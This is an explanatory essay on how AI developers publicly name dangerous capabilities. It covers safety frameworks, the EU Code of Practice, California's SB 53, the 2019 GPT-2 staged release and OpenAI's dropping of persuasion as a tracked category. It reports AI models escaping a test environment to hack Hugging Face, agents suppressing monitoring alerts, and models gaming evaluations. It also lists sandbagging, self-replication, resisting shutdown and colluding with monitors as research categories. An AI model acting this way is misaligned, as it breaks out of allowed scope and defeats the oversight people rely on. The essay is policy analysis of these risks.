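# How AI developers decide which dangerous capabilities to name in public, and what follows when they do

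## What it means for a developer to name a dangerous capability

Companies that build large AI models sometimes announce, before or with a release, that a model may be dangerous in a particular area, usually biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both done this, and the practice goes back at least to 2019. An area that a developer singles out in this way is a named domain. The danger can come from misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm, or from an unauthorised action, where the model does something harmful or out of scope that nobody told it to do.

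Outsiders can rarely check a developer's claim about a dangerous capability on the day it is announced, because the developer has the model first. How far they should trust the claim depends on exactly what the developer said, what the law required it to say, and what it stood to gain or lose by saying it.

### Lists, forecasts and classifications

A developer's standing list of dangers appears in its safety framework, a published document in which it states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework (first published in December 2023, revised in April 2025), and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. The levels, called capability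 thresholds, describe how capable a model must be before the developer owes stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, and calls a domain with these levels a tracked category. It has its own criteria for listing a domain and has removed one, persuasion. A standing list commits a developer to testing for the listed dangers but makes no claim about any existing model.

In a forecast, a developer predicts that a future model will probably cross a threshold, and may also say by when. OpenAI made such a forecast about hacking in December 2025. Forecasts are easy to make, and one with neither a date nor a probability can never turn out wrong.

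A classification applies to one model. At or before launch, the developer says that the model has crossed a threshold, or that it will treat the model as though it had. The reasons usually appear in the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its safety tests and their results. The classification is precautionary when the developer has not shown that the model is past the threshold but cannot rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies made precautionary classifications in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Such a classification partly reflects the quality of the tests, because a developer can be unable to rule out a danger after a crude test that could never have settled the question or after a careful one that came close to finding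 the danger.

### The EU Code of Practice

Until recently, a developer could choose which dangerous capabilities to list, or publish no list at all. Two legal texts have changed that. The European one, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), explains how a provider can meet the EU AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models (models that can do a wide variety of tasks), and heavier duties on providers of the few most advanced ones, which are those with systemic risk.

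The European Commission describes the Code, dated 10 July 2025, as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The duties in the AI Act are mandatory and have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission said it would focus enforcement for companies that sign the Code on whether they follow it. The rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had said beforehand that it would not sign, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

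Signatories must assess four "specified systemic risks" whatever they think of their own model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN): the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain.
- Loss of control: the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
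- Harmful manipulation: the risk of strategically distorting what people believe or do, where the targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents and the concentration of power. But the four are the only risks that the Code requires every signatory to consider by name, and the only ones for which signatories must always define risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier must add another.

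The Code also requires forecasts. For each risk with tiers, the framework must estimate when the developer reasonably foresees having a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far. A range of dates will do, or a probability distribution, with the assumptions written out. Once a model exists, the developer may put it on the market only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for the chance that its tests missed something. It then owes the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a Model Report explaining that judgement by the time of launch. (An acting-in-good-faith developer can get up to 15 business days more if it hands in an interim report.)

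Almost all of this goes to the regulator. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. The public is entitled only to summaries of the framework and the Model Report, with removals to protect safeguards and commercial secrets, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. So a European forecast of the next dangerous model may well exist that only the company and the AI Office have read.

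### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one California later enacted, and convened a working group to design an alternative (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The group's approach was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it, and gives public bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

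Newsom signed the resulting act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, by the account of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

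- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's wording omits manipulation and covers hacking more narrowly than the EU Code does. It seems to exclude a criminal who steers a model through a break-in step by step, because a human is supervising the model. That case is central to the EU Code's definition.

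A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten items, including how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how it uses third parties to assess them, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover.

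| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing list | Four compulsory risks with measurable tiers, plus any others the developer identifies | Published framework with the developer's own thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Forecast | Estimated dates for passing the highest tier reached so far | None |
| Classification of one model | Model Report to the AI Office by launch; public summary where necessary | Public summary of assessments and results by launch |

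A million dollars is a small sum for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. The provision that makes a developer liable for failing to follow its own framework is probably stronger, since it turns a voluntary promise into a legal obligation. The developer still sets the thresholds, though, and can change them if it explains why.

The act also left a gap that showed within months. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The reason appears to be the act's definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days. The definition requires death or bodily injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way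 that materially raises catastrophic risk. The EU Code has a lower threshold and calls for a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### Capability, likelihood of harm, and what safeguards leave over

One example of a capability is guiding a biology student through a step that used to need an expert. Testers often measure this as uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. SB 53 contains a rough version of the same idea, since it excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere.

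For a dangerous capability to lead to harm, somebody has to want to cause harm, get the materials, complete every step the model can't help with, and avoid detection. Safeguards reduce the risk further, such as when the model refuses some requests or the developer monitors use or gives access only to people it has vetted. The EU Code requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a "fully elicited" model, one that testers have pushed to show the most it can do.

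People who argue about a developer's warning are often talking about different things, such as the model's capability, its safeguards or the likelihood of an attack. A critic who tries the public product and gets a refusal has learned something about the safeguards but very little about the capability. A developer that demonstrates an alarming capability in the laboratory has not shown that an attack is now likely. A system card can rate either a weak model or a strong model with good safeguards as "low risk", but the strong model is far more dangerous if someone steals it or finds a way around its refusals.

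So it matters a great deal which version of a model outsiders can test. Independent evaluators test models from outside the developer. The best known are two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the non-profit METR. Samwald and colleagues define "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. For monitoring after launch, the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of such evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safety measures. A signatory normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

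Even evaluators with good access to a model could miss a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks one than it was a few years ago.

### Why a developer would speak

Different motives predict different behaviour around an announcement, and outsiders can observe that behaviour. They can't tell a company's motive from the announcement alone, and a company may have several at once.

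If the developer wants to give defenders time, it should issue the warning well before general release, since a warning on launch day does little for them. The warning should include details that defenders can use, and the people who have to fix the software or guard the laboratory supplies should get early access.

A developer that wants to bind itself should set the threshold before it knows the test results, attach a consequence, and accept that consequence when a model reaches the threshold, even if this delays a product. It is a bad sign if the developer moves the threshold just as a model reaches it.

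If developers name dangerous capabilities because the law requires it, those under the same law should name much the same domains, in much the same terms, by the deadline. Fear of liability should also lead them to issue many vague warnings, which cover many domains, repeat phrases such as "cannot rule out", and come with few changes to the product. The good-faith exception in SB 53 gives lawyers some reason to prefer such warnings.

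If a developer hopes to influence policy, we would expect it to time its statements to legislation and favour rules it already meets. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 while saying it would prefer federal rules. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks, so the law required fewer changes from them than from any rival that was not. OpenAI's motives are harder to infer. It had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes its request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI may have learned from the accident, but it is equally plausible that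 it expected tougher rules anyway and wanted to help write them.

A developer that names a dangerous capability to win trust is likely to invite outside testers and publish what they find, including the unflattering parts. The European Commission presents trust as one of the benefits of signing its Code.

Developers may also name dangerous capabilities because doing so helps sell their models. A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a paying customer, so calling it "too dangerous to release widely" also advertises its abilities. If this motive dominates, warnings would cluster in domains where the dangerous skill is also valuable to customers, such as hacking. Manipulation mostly doesn't fit this pattern, since few companies would want to advertise that their chatbot distorts people's beliefs. Developers would also emphasize their models' successes and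 be slow to let outsiders measure them.

Some behaviour has more than one plausible explanation. Restricting a model to selected partners gives defenders a head start, but it also makes access scarce. It is more telling whether the developer lost anything by giving the warning and whether the warning let others check the claim.

### Why a developer would keep quiet

A public warning can reach attackers as well as defenders. Someone who had never thought of using a model for a certain crime can learn from the warning that the model's developer considers it good at that crime. Both legal texts allow for this risk. SB 53 permits redactions necessary to protect public safety, national security, the developer's cybersecurity or its trade secrets, but the developer must describe the character of each redaction, justify it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The risk of informing attackers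 is a decent reason to withhold details, but a weak reason to withhold the name of a domain already widely recognized as dangerous.

The less respectable reason for not naming a dangerous capability is commercial. A warning can delay a launch, frighten customers and bring in regulators. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that AI companies have strong "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its analysis of SB 1047.

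Legal exposure became a concrete worry on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Its central allegation is that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose "to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this theory, OpenAI is to blame because it knew of the danger, and a company's published warnings are an obvious place to look for proof that it knew. Attorney General Rob Bonta has already cited OpenAI's October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

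The same lawsuit also gives the company reasons not to write less down, even though a cautious lawyer might advise it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive and complains of a lack of transparency, and his office says the company has left detailed questions unanswered. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident. Bonta's claims are still allegations in a newly filed case. If they succeed, the developer at greatest legal risk may be one that names a danger in public and then does too little about it.

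### How much a warning should change anyone's mind

The incentives matter because they determine what a warning is worth as evidence. The following numbers are invented, and only the arithmetic is real.

Suppose that 20 models in every 100 are dangerous in some domain. Developers flag 90% of the dangerous ones, which makes 18. They are also cautious, or afraid of being sued, and flag 30% of the 80 safe ones, which makes 24. Someone who hears a warning is looking at one of 42 flagged models, of which 18 are dangerous:

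0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

The warning has more than doubled the probability of danger, from 20% to 43%, and the model is still more likely safe than not.

Now suppose that flagging a model costs revenue, so developers flag only 5% of safe models, or 4 of the 80. They still flag 18 dangerous models, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous rises to 18 out of 22, or 82%. The announcement may be worded identically in both cases, but the warning is stronger evidence of danger here because the cost deters developers from warning without good reason.

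The second case assumes that making warnings burdensome deters only the needless ones, but it could easily deter needed ones too. If developers flagged only half of the dangerous models, a flagged model would still have a 71% chance of being dangerous (10 out of 14). But about 12% of unflagged models would also be dangerous (10 out of 86), compared with under 3% when developers flag nine in ten dangerous models. A rule that makes warnings burdensome can therefore make each warning more believable while leaving more dangerous models unflagged.

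Nobody knows the real rates. Estimating them would take a record of which warnings held up and which dangers went unmentioned, and that means comparing what developers named with what others found. For any one model and domain, the comparison can come out in four ways that matter:

- Named and confirmed: the developer named the danger, and an independent evaluator or a real incident then showed the capability.
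- Named but unconfirmed: the developer named it, and no outside evidence has borne it out.
- Not named but found: outsiders or an incident revealed a danger that the developer had not named.
- Not named and untested: the developer was silent, and nobody else has looked.

The uneventful case is a domain that nobody named and that outsiders tested without finding anything. "Confirmed" here applies to the capability and does not mean that harm is likely or that safeguards have failed. "Named but unconfirmed" covers both claims that outsiders tested and could not reproduce and claims that no outsider had the access to test. A failure to reproduce the claim should lower confidence in the developer, while a lack of access should hardly change it. A precautionary classification can also stay unconfirmed for good without anyone having been wrong, since the developer never claimed to have shown the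 danger.

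## GPT-2 in 2019: a text generator held back over fears of misuse

On 14 February 2019, nearly five years before it published its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it. Enough time has passed that most of the evidence about the case is now available, and people still cite it when they suspect a developer of advertising a model by calling it dangerous.

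### The announcement

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and by repeating this it could continue a passage for a page or more. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. The broader worry was that such models would make disinformation campaigns cheaper.

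OpenAI published little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. It released hand-picked samples and estimated that on familiar topics, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of the model's attempts were reasonable. It admitted that the model did badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. The closest it came to demonstrating misuse was a version trained further on Amazon reviews, which could write a review for a given star rating and product category. OpenAI did not report testing whether readers believed the text or whether the model would help a propagandist get more done.

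OpenAI withheld the full trained model, the training data and the training code. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker before the public. OpenAI said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first, while the field discussed what to do. It promised to return to the question in six months.

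### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI turned the decision into a procedure it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions of the model, with time between releases to look for misuse and study the risks.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | Code for generating text, technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
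| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

(OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions. They are the same models.)

OpenAI also gave four outside groups access to the unreleased versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output, and the University of Oregon studied its biases.

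Other developers had released larger language models by November, so withholding the full GPT-2 no longer protected much. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway because it wanted to give the field a full example of the method. Staged release remained in use after the controversy, but it works only while the developer can keep the larger model private. When Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

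### Did readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch ran the main studies of whether readers found GPT-2's writing credible. In the first, a person chose the best of the articles the model generated, as a disinformation team might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the same post, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

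The second study used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the opening sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, and one noticed that a story referred to two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but none said they thought a machine had written what they read.

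OpenAI cited the small final increase in credibility, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is sound but limited. The larger increase was between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and Kreps and McCain wrote up that result in October, two months after the 774-million version had been released. The study also had no human-written stories for comparison, so it couldn't show whether GPT-2 was better or worse than an ordinary propagandist. Readers can also find a story credible without changing their minds because of it.

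### Could anyone detect it, and did anyone misuse it?

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, reports how well the model's text could be detected. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version and 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on the largest rose to 93% when the model could choose only among the 40 most likely next words. Extra training of GPT-2 on Amazon reviews brought accuracy down to 76%. By November OpenAI had built a better detector from another language model, which was right about 95% of the time on text from the full GPT-2.

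A detector that accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because it has to check so much human writing. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a site, and that the detector correctly classified 95% of both human and machine posts. It would catch 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, about one in eleven flagged posts in this example would be human-written.

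The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models used the vocabulary of each collection and mostly kept to its ideology. An existing detector, built for a rival model called Grover, missed most of their output in a small first test. But it almost never mistook human writing for machine output, so if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, an investigator would have good grounds for suspicion.

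OpenAI also watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues report no direct misuse of GPT-2. Some people discussed misusing it, but they showed little technical understanding. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May.

The monitoring is weak evidence that the full model was safe, because until November the public had only the smaller versions and whatever outsiders had built. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

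### Outsiders rebuild the model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the first to try to reproduce GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the work took about 200 hours and cost 600 to 800 euros, plus a large amount of free computing from Google. He said he would publish his copy on 1 July 2019 unless someone persuaded him not to. After talking to OpenAI staff and to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, he did not release it.

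In an *Addendum*, Leahy reported that his model was much worse than GPT-2 at predicting text. It scored 43.79 on a standard test called WikiText-2, where lower is better, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already released, although he believed the faults were easy to fix.

Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, got further. In August, they and their colleagues released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy, described in *OpenGPT-2*, that scored similarly to the original on most of the datasets they tried. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the published code for Grover, and Google again provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. They argued that if two students could do this, many other people could too, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written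 text. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

Withholding the model therefore kept a comparable one out of public hands for about six months, and may not have delayed a government at all. Whether six months is worthwhile depends on who is delayed. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have produced it themselves. A spammer with some programming ability and no free access to a supercomputer fits that description well. OpenAI similarly concluded that its caution mainly affected attackers of low and middling skill.

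Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that several months was too long, since people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. But a software company can usually write a patch in weeks and send it to every user, and no similar fix exists for readers who believe what they read. This makes openness less useful to defenders than in computer security. It also weakens the case for delay, which only postpones the harm unless somebody uses the time to prepare. OpenAI did use some of the time to work on the studies and detectors.

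Training a model like GPT-2 kept getting cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, later reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672 (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a model of that class at around $20.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

Within a day, critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Packt Hub collected some of the first reactions on Twitter. The AI researcher Mark Riedl called the announcement "a win-win-win for OpenAI". He said the work was good, withholding it made it look even better while preventing anyone from checking, and the company got to talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar, another researcher, accused the company of hyping the model, spreading fear and obstructing science. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and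 OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that academic language researchers had responded mostly negatively, and that many thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI was withholding it only to get into the news.

Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, complained that he knew of journalists who had seen the large model but of no researchers who had. If he was right, OpenAI had given early access to people less able than researchers to test its claim.

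OpenAI's defenders mostly argued that the field needed to practise, not that GPT-2 was a grave threat. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, told critics that part of the aim was to work out how to assess such risks and who should do it. Leahy came round to a stronger version of this argument, which *The Hacker Learns to Trust* quotes at length. He wrote that someone would eventually build something "truly dangerous", and that researchers needed shared safety norms before then. He thought they should be able to delay a release without ridicule, even if their fears turned out to be wrong.

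OpenAI's actions after February fit the rehearsal account fairly well. It had described the decision as an experiment, it revisited the question after six months as promised, and it published results that made its own model look less special, including the finding that the full version's output was barely more credible than the previous version's. A company interested only in headlines had little reason to spend nine months on this. On the day of the announcement, though, the critics had a strong case, because they had only hand-picked samples, no measurements of harm and no way to run the model. OpenAI was also recruiting in the same post, and it could well have wanted both the attention and the practice.

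The rehearsal argument has a drawback that its supporters tended to overlook. It works just as well if the model is harmless, so it gives no reason to think the model is dangerous. Most people who read the news took it as a warning about GPT-2 itself, and when no disaster followed, they had some reason to discount the next warning. Critics revived the charge in 2026 against Anthropic over Claude Mythos Preview. The Guardian opinion piece *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026) used GPT-2 to argue that when OpenAI announces a danger, investors take it as a sign of how powerful the company's technology is.

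Clark has since conceded part of the critics' point. In a 2024 essay that Willison quotes, he wrote that well-grounded forecasts of AI risks do come true eventually, but that people in his position have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He seems to be right about persuasion, since experiments in 2026 found AI systems more persuasive than skilled humans. But those systems were far stronger than GPT-2, so the results don't show that GPT-2 was dangerous in 2019.

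### Which of the named misuses held up

OpenAI named the ability to write fake articles and reviews as a danger, and research confirmed that GPT-2 had it. Kreps and McCain showed that many readers found GPT-2's news stories credible, but their work was not fully independent, because OpenAI generated the stories and Kreps co-authored its report. An outside group, Adelani and colleagues, found that the 124-million-parameter version could write convincing fake Yelp and Amazon reviews after some extra training. OpenAI was therefore right about the danger of fake reviews, at least, but it had already let anyone download a model that could be trained to write them.

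OpenAI named impersonation, spam and phishing as possible misuses, but these remained unconfirmed. None of the four partnerships focused on them, and the forum monitoring found discussion of spam and phishing but no sign that anyone had started building a tool.

The most important claim, that GPT-2 would make disinformation cheaper to produce, also remained unconfirmed. Testing it would have required an experiment to measure how much the model helped people produce disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues named the time and expertise a model saves as a key consideration in judging its potential for misuse, but they reported no such experiment.

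## OpenAI's list of tracked capabilities and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI feared that GPT-2 could be used for disinformation, which is a danger of persuasion. It included persuasion in its first formal list of dangerous capabilities in December 2023 and removed it sixteen months later. OpenAI has not removed any other domain from the framework altogether. It published its criteria for choosing domains in the same document that removed persuasion, so outsiders can check the decision against them.

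### The lists of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four domains: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Autonomy covered a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and do AI research with little human help. OpenAI had already named much the same four in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit that autumn. In the framework, OpenAI gave no criteria for what belonged on the list. It called the four the "minimal set" of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine, and said the list was almost certainly incomplete.

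Each domain had four levels, from Low to Critical. For persuasion, a Low model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a Medium one was about as persuasive as a typical op-ed or a conversation with an ordinary person. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI didn't define further. A Critical model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI's main worry was that strong persuasion takes people a lot of work, while a model could supply it at almost no cost. It sketched eight tests, on subjects such as political conversations, charitable donations and phishing emails. In a worked example, a newly trained model reaches High for persuasion, and OpenAI holds it back until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium.

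OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the model itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new lower tier of "research categories". It split model autonomy into parts and kept only self-improvement on the tracked list. It dropped persuasion from the tracked list and did not make it a research category.

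OpenAI also changed its rules for releasing models. In 2023 it could release a model only if the model scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. In 2025 it kept two levels, High and Critical, and allowed the release of a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified them. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a loosening, since OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above Medium. The old score already took safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than it sounds, although the old rule did at least produce a score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed outside critique, objects that the new text never specifies how confident OpenAI must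 be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside checks. In 2023 it said that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but according to the critique, it ignored this commitment. In 2025 it promised outside testing only where it judges that a release warrants it and good testers are available. It reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

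### What a research category does

The research categories cover capabilities that do not meet the criteria for tracking but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI lists five, each with a "potential response".

| Research category | What it covers | Potential response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, enough for a serious attack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
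| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than in real use, so that the results mislead | Use test methods that overcome it, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models, sabotaging controls | Require safeguards that withstand it if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
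| Nuclear and radiological | Helping to create a radiological threat, or a nuclear one without detection | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

(Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend.)

For these five, OpenAI commits to researching how each harm could happen, developing ways to measure the capability, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, receives periodic reviews. But research categories have no High or Critical levels, and OpenAI's promise to publish capability evaluations for major releases covers only tracked categories. If a model proved alarmingly good at copying itself, nothing in the framework would automatically stop its release. OpenAI would have reason to start tracking the capability, and could then set a threshold.

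Parts of the old persuasion category remain in this tier. In 2023 OpenAI listed deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. It now lists social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards. OpenAI mainly dropped the part about changing people's opinions.

### Five criteria, applied to biology and persuasion

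OpenAI now tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria, which it says it based partly on a framework published by Meta:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a "causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI enables.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- **Severe:** there is a plausible account of how the capability would cause severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
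- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The description includes the scale, the cost and the kind of person responsible.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

Biological weapons meet all five criteria. The pathway is plausible, since a model could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI measures the risk by testing what a model knows about each stage of the process. These tests are proxies, because nobody can ethically test the harm itself. The harm is severe, and OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions. Governments and experts could already make biological weapons in 2021,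 so the risk counts as net new only because the criterion considers who can make them and at what cost. Biological weapons meet the last criterion because deaths are irreversible and a new disease may spread before anyone has a vaccine.

OpenAI never said which criterion persuasion fails. It wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", in a sentence where it also stresses its definition of severe harm, so persuasion probably fails mainly on severity.

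Persuasion is a plausible route to severe harm, at least loosely. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a model rated Critical for persuasion would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy. Persuasion is only partly measurable, because researchers can measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion but have no good way to convert a five-point shift on a survey into an estimate of deaths or economic damage.

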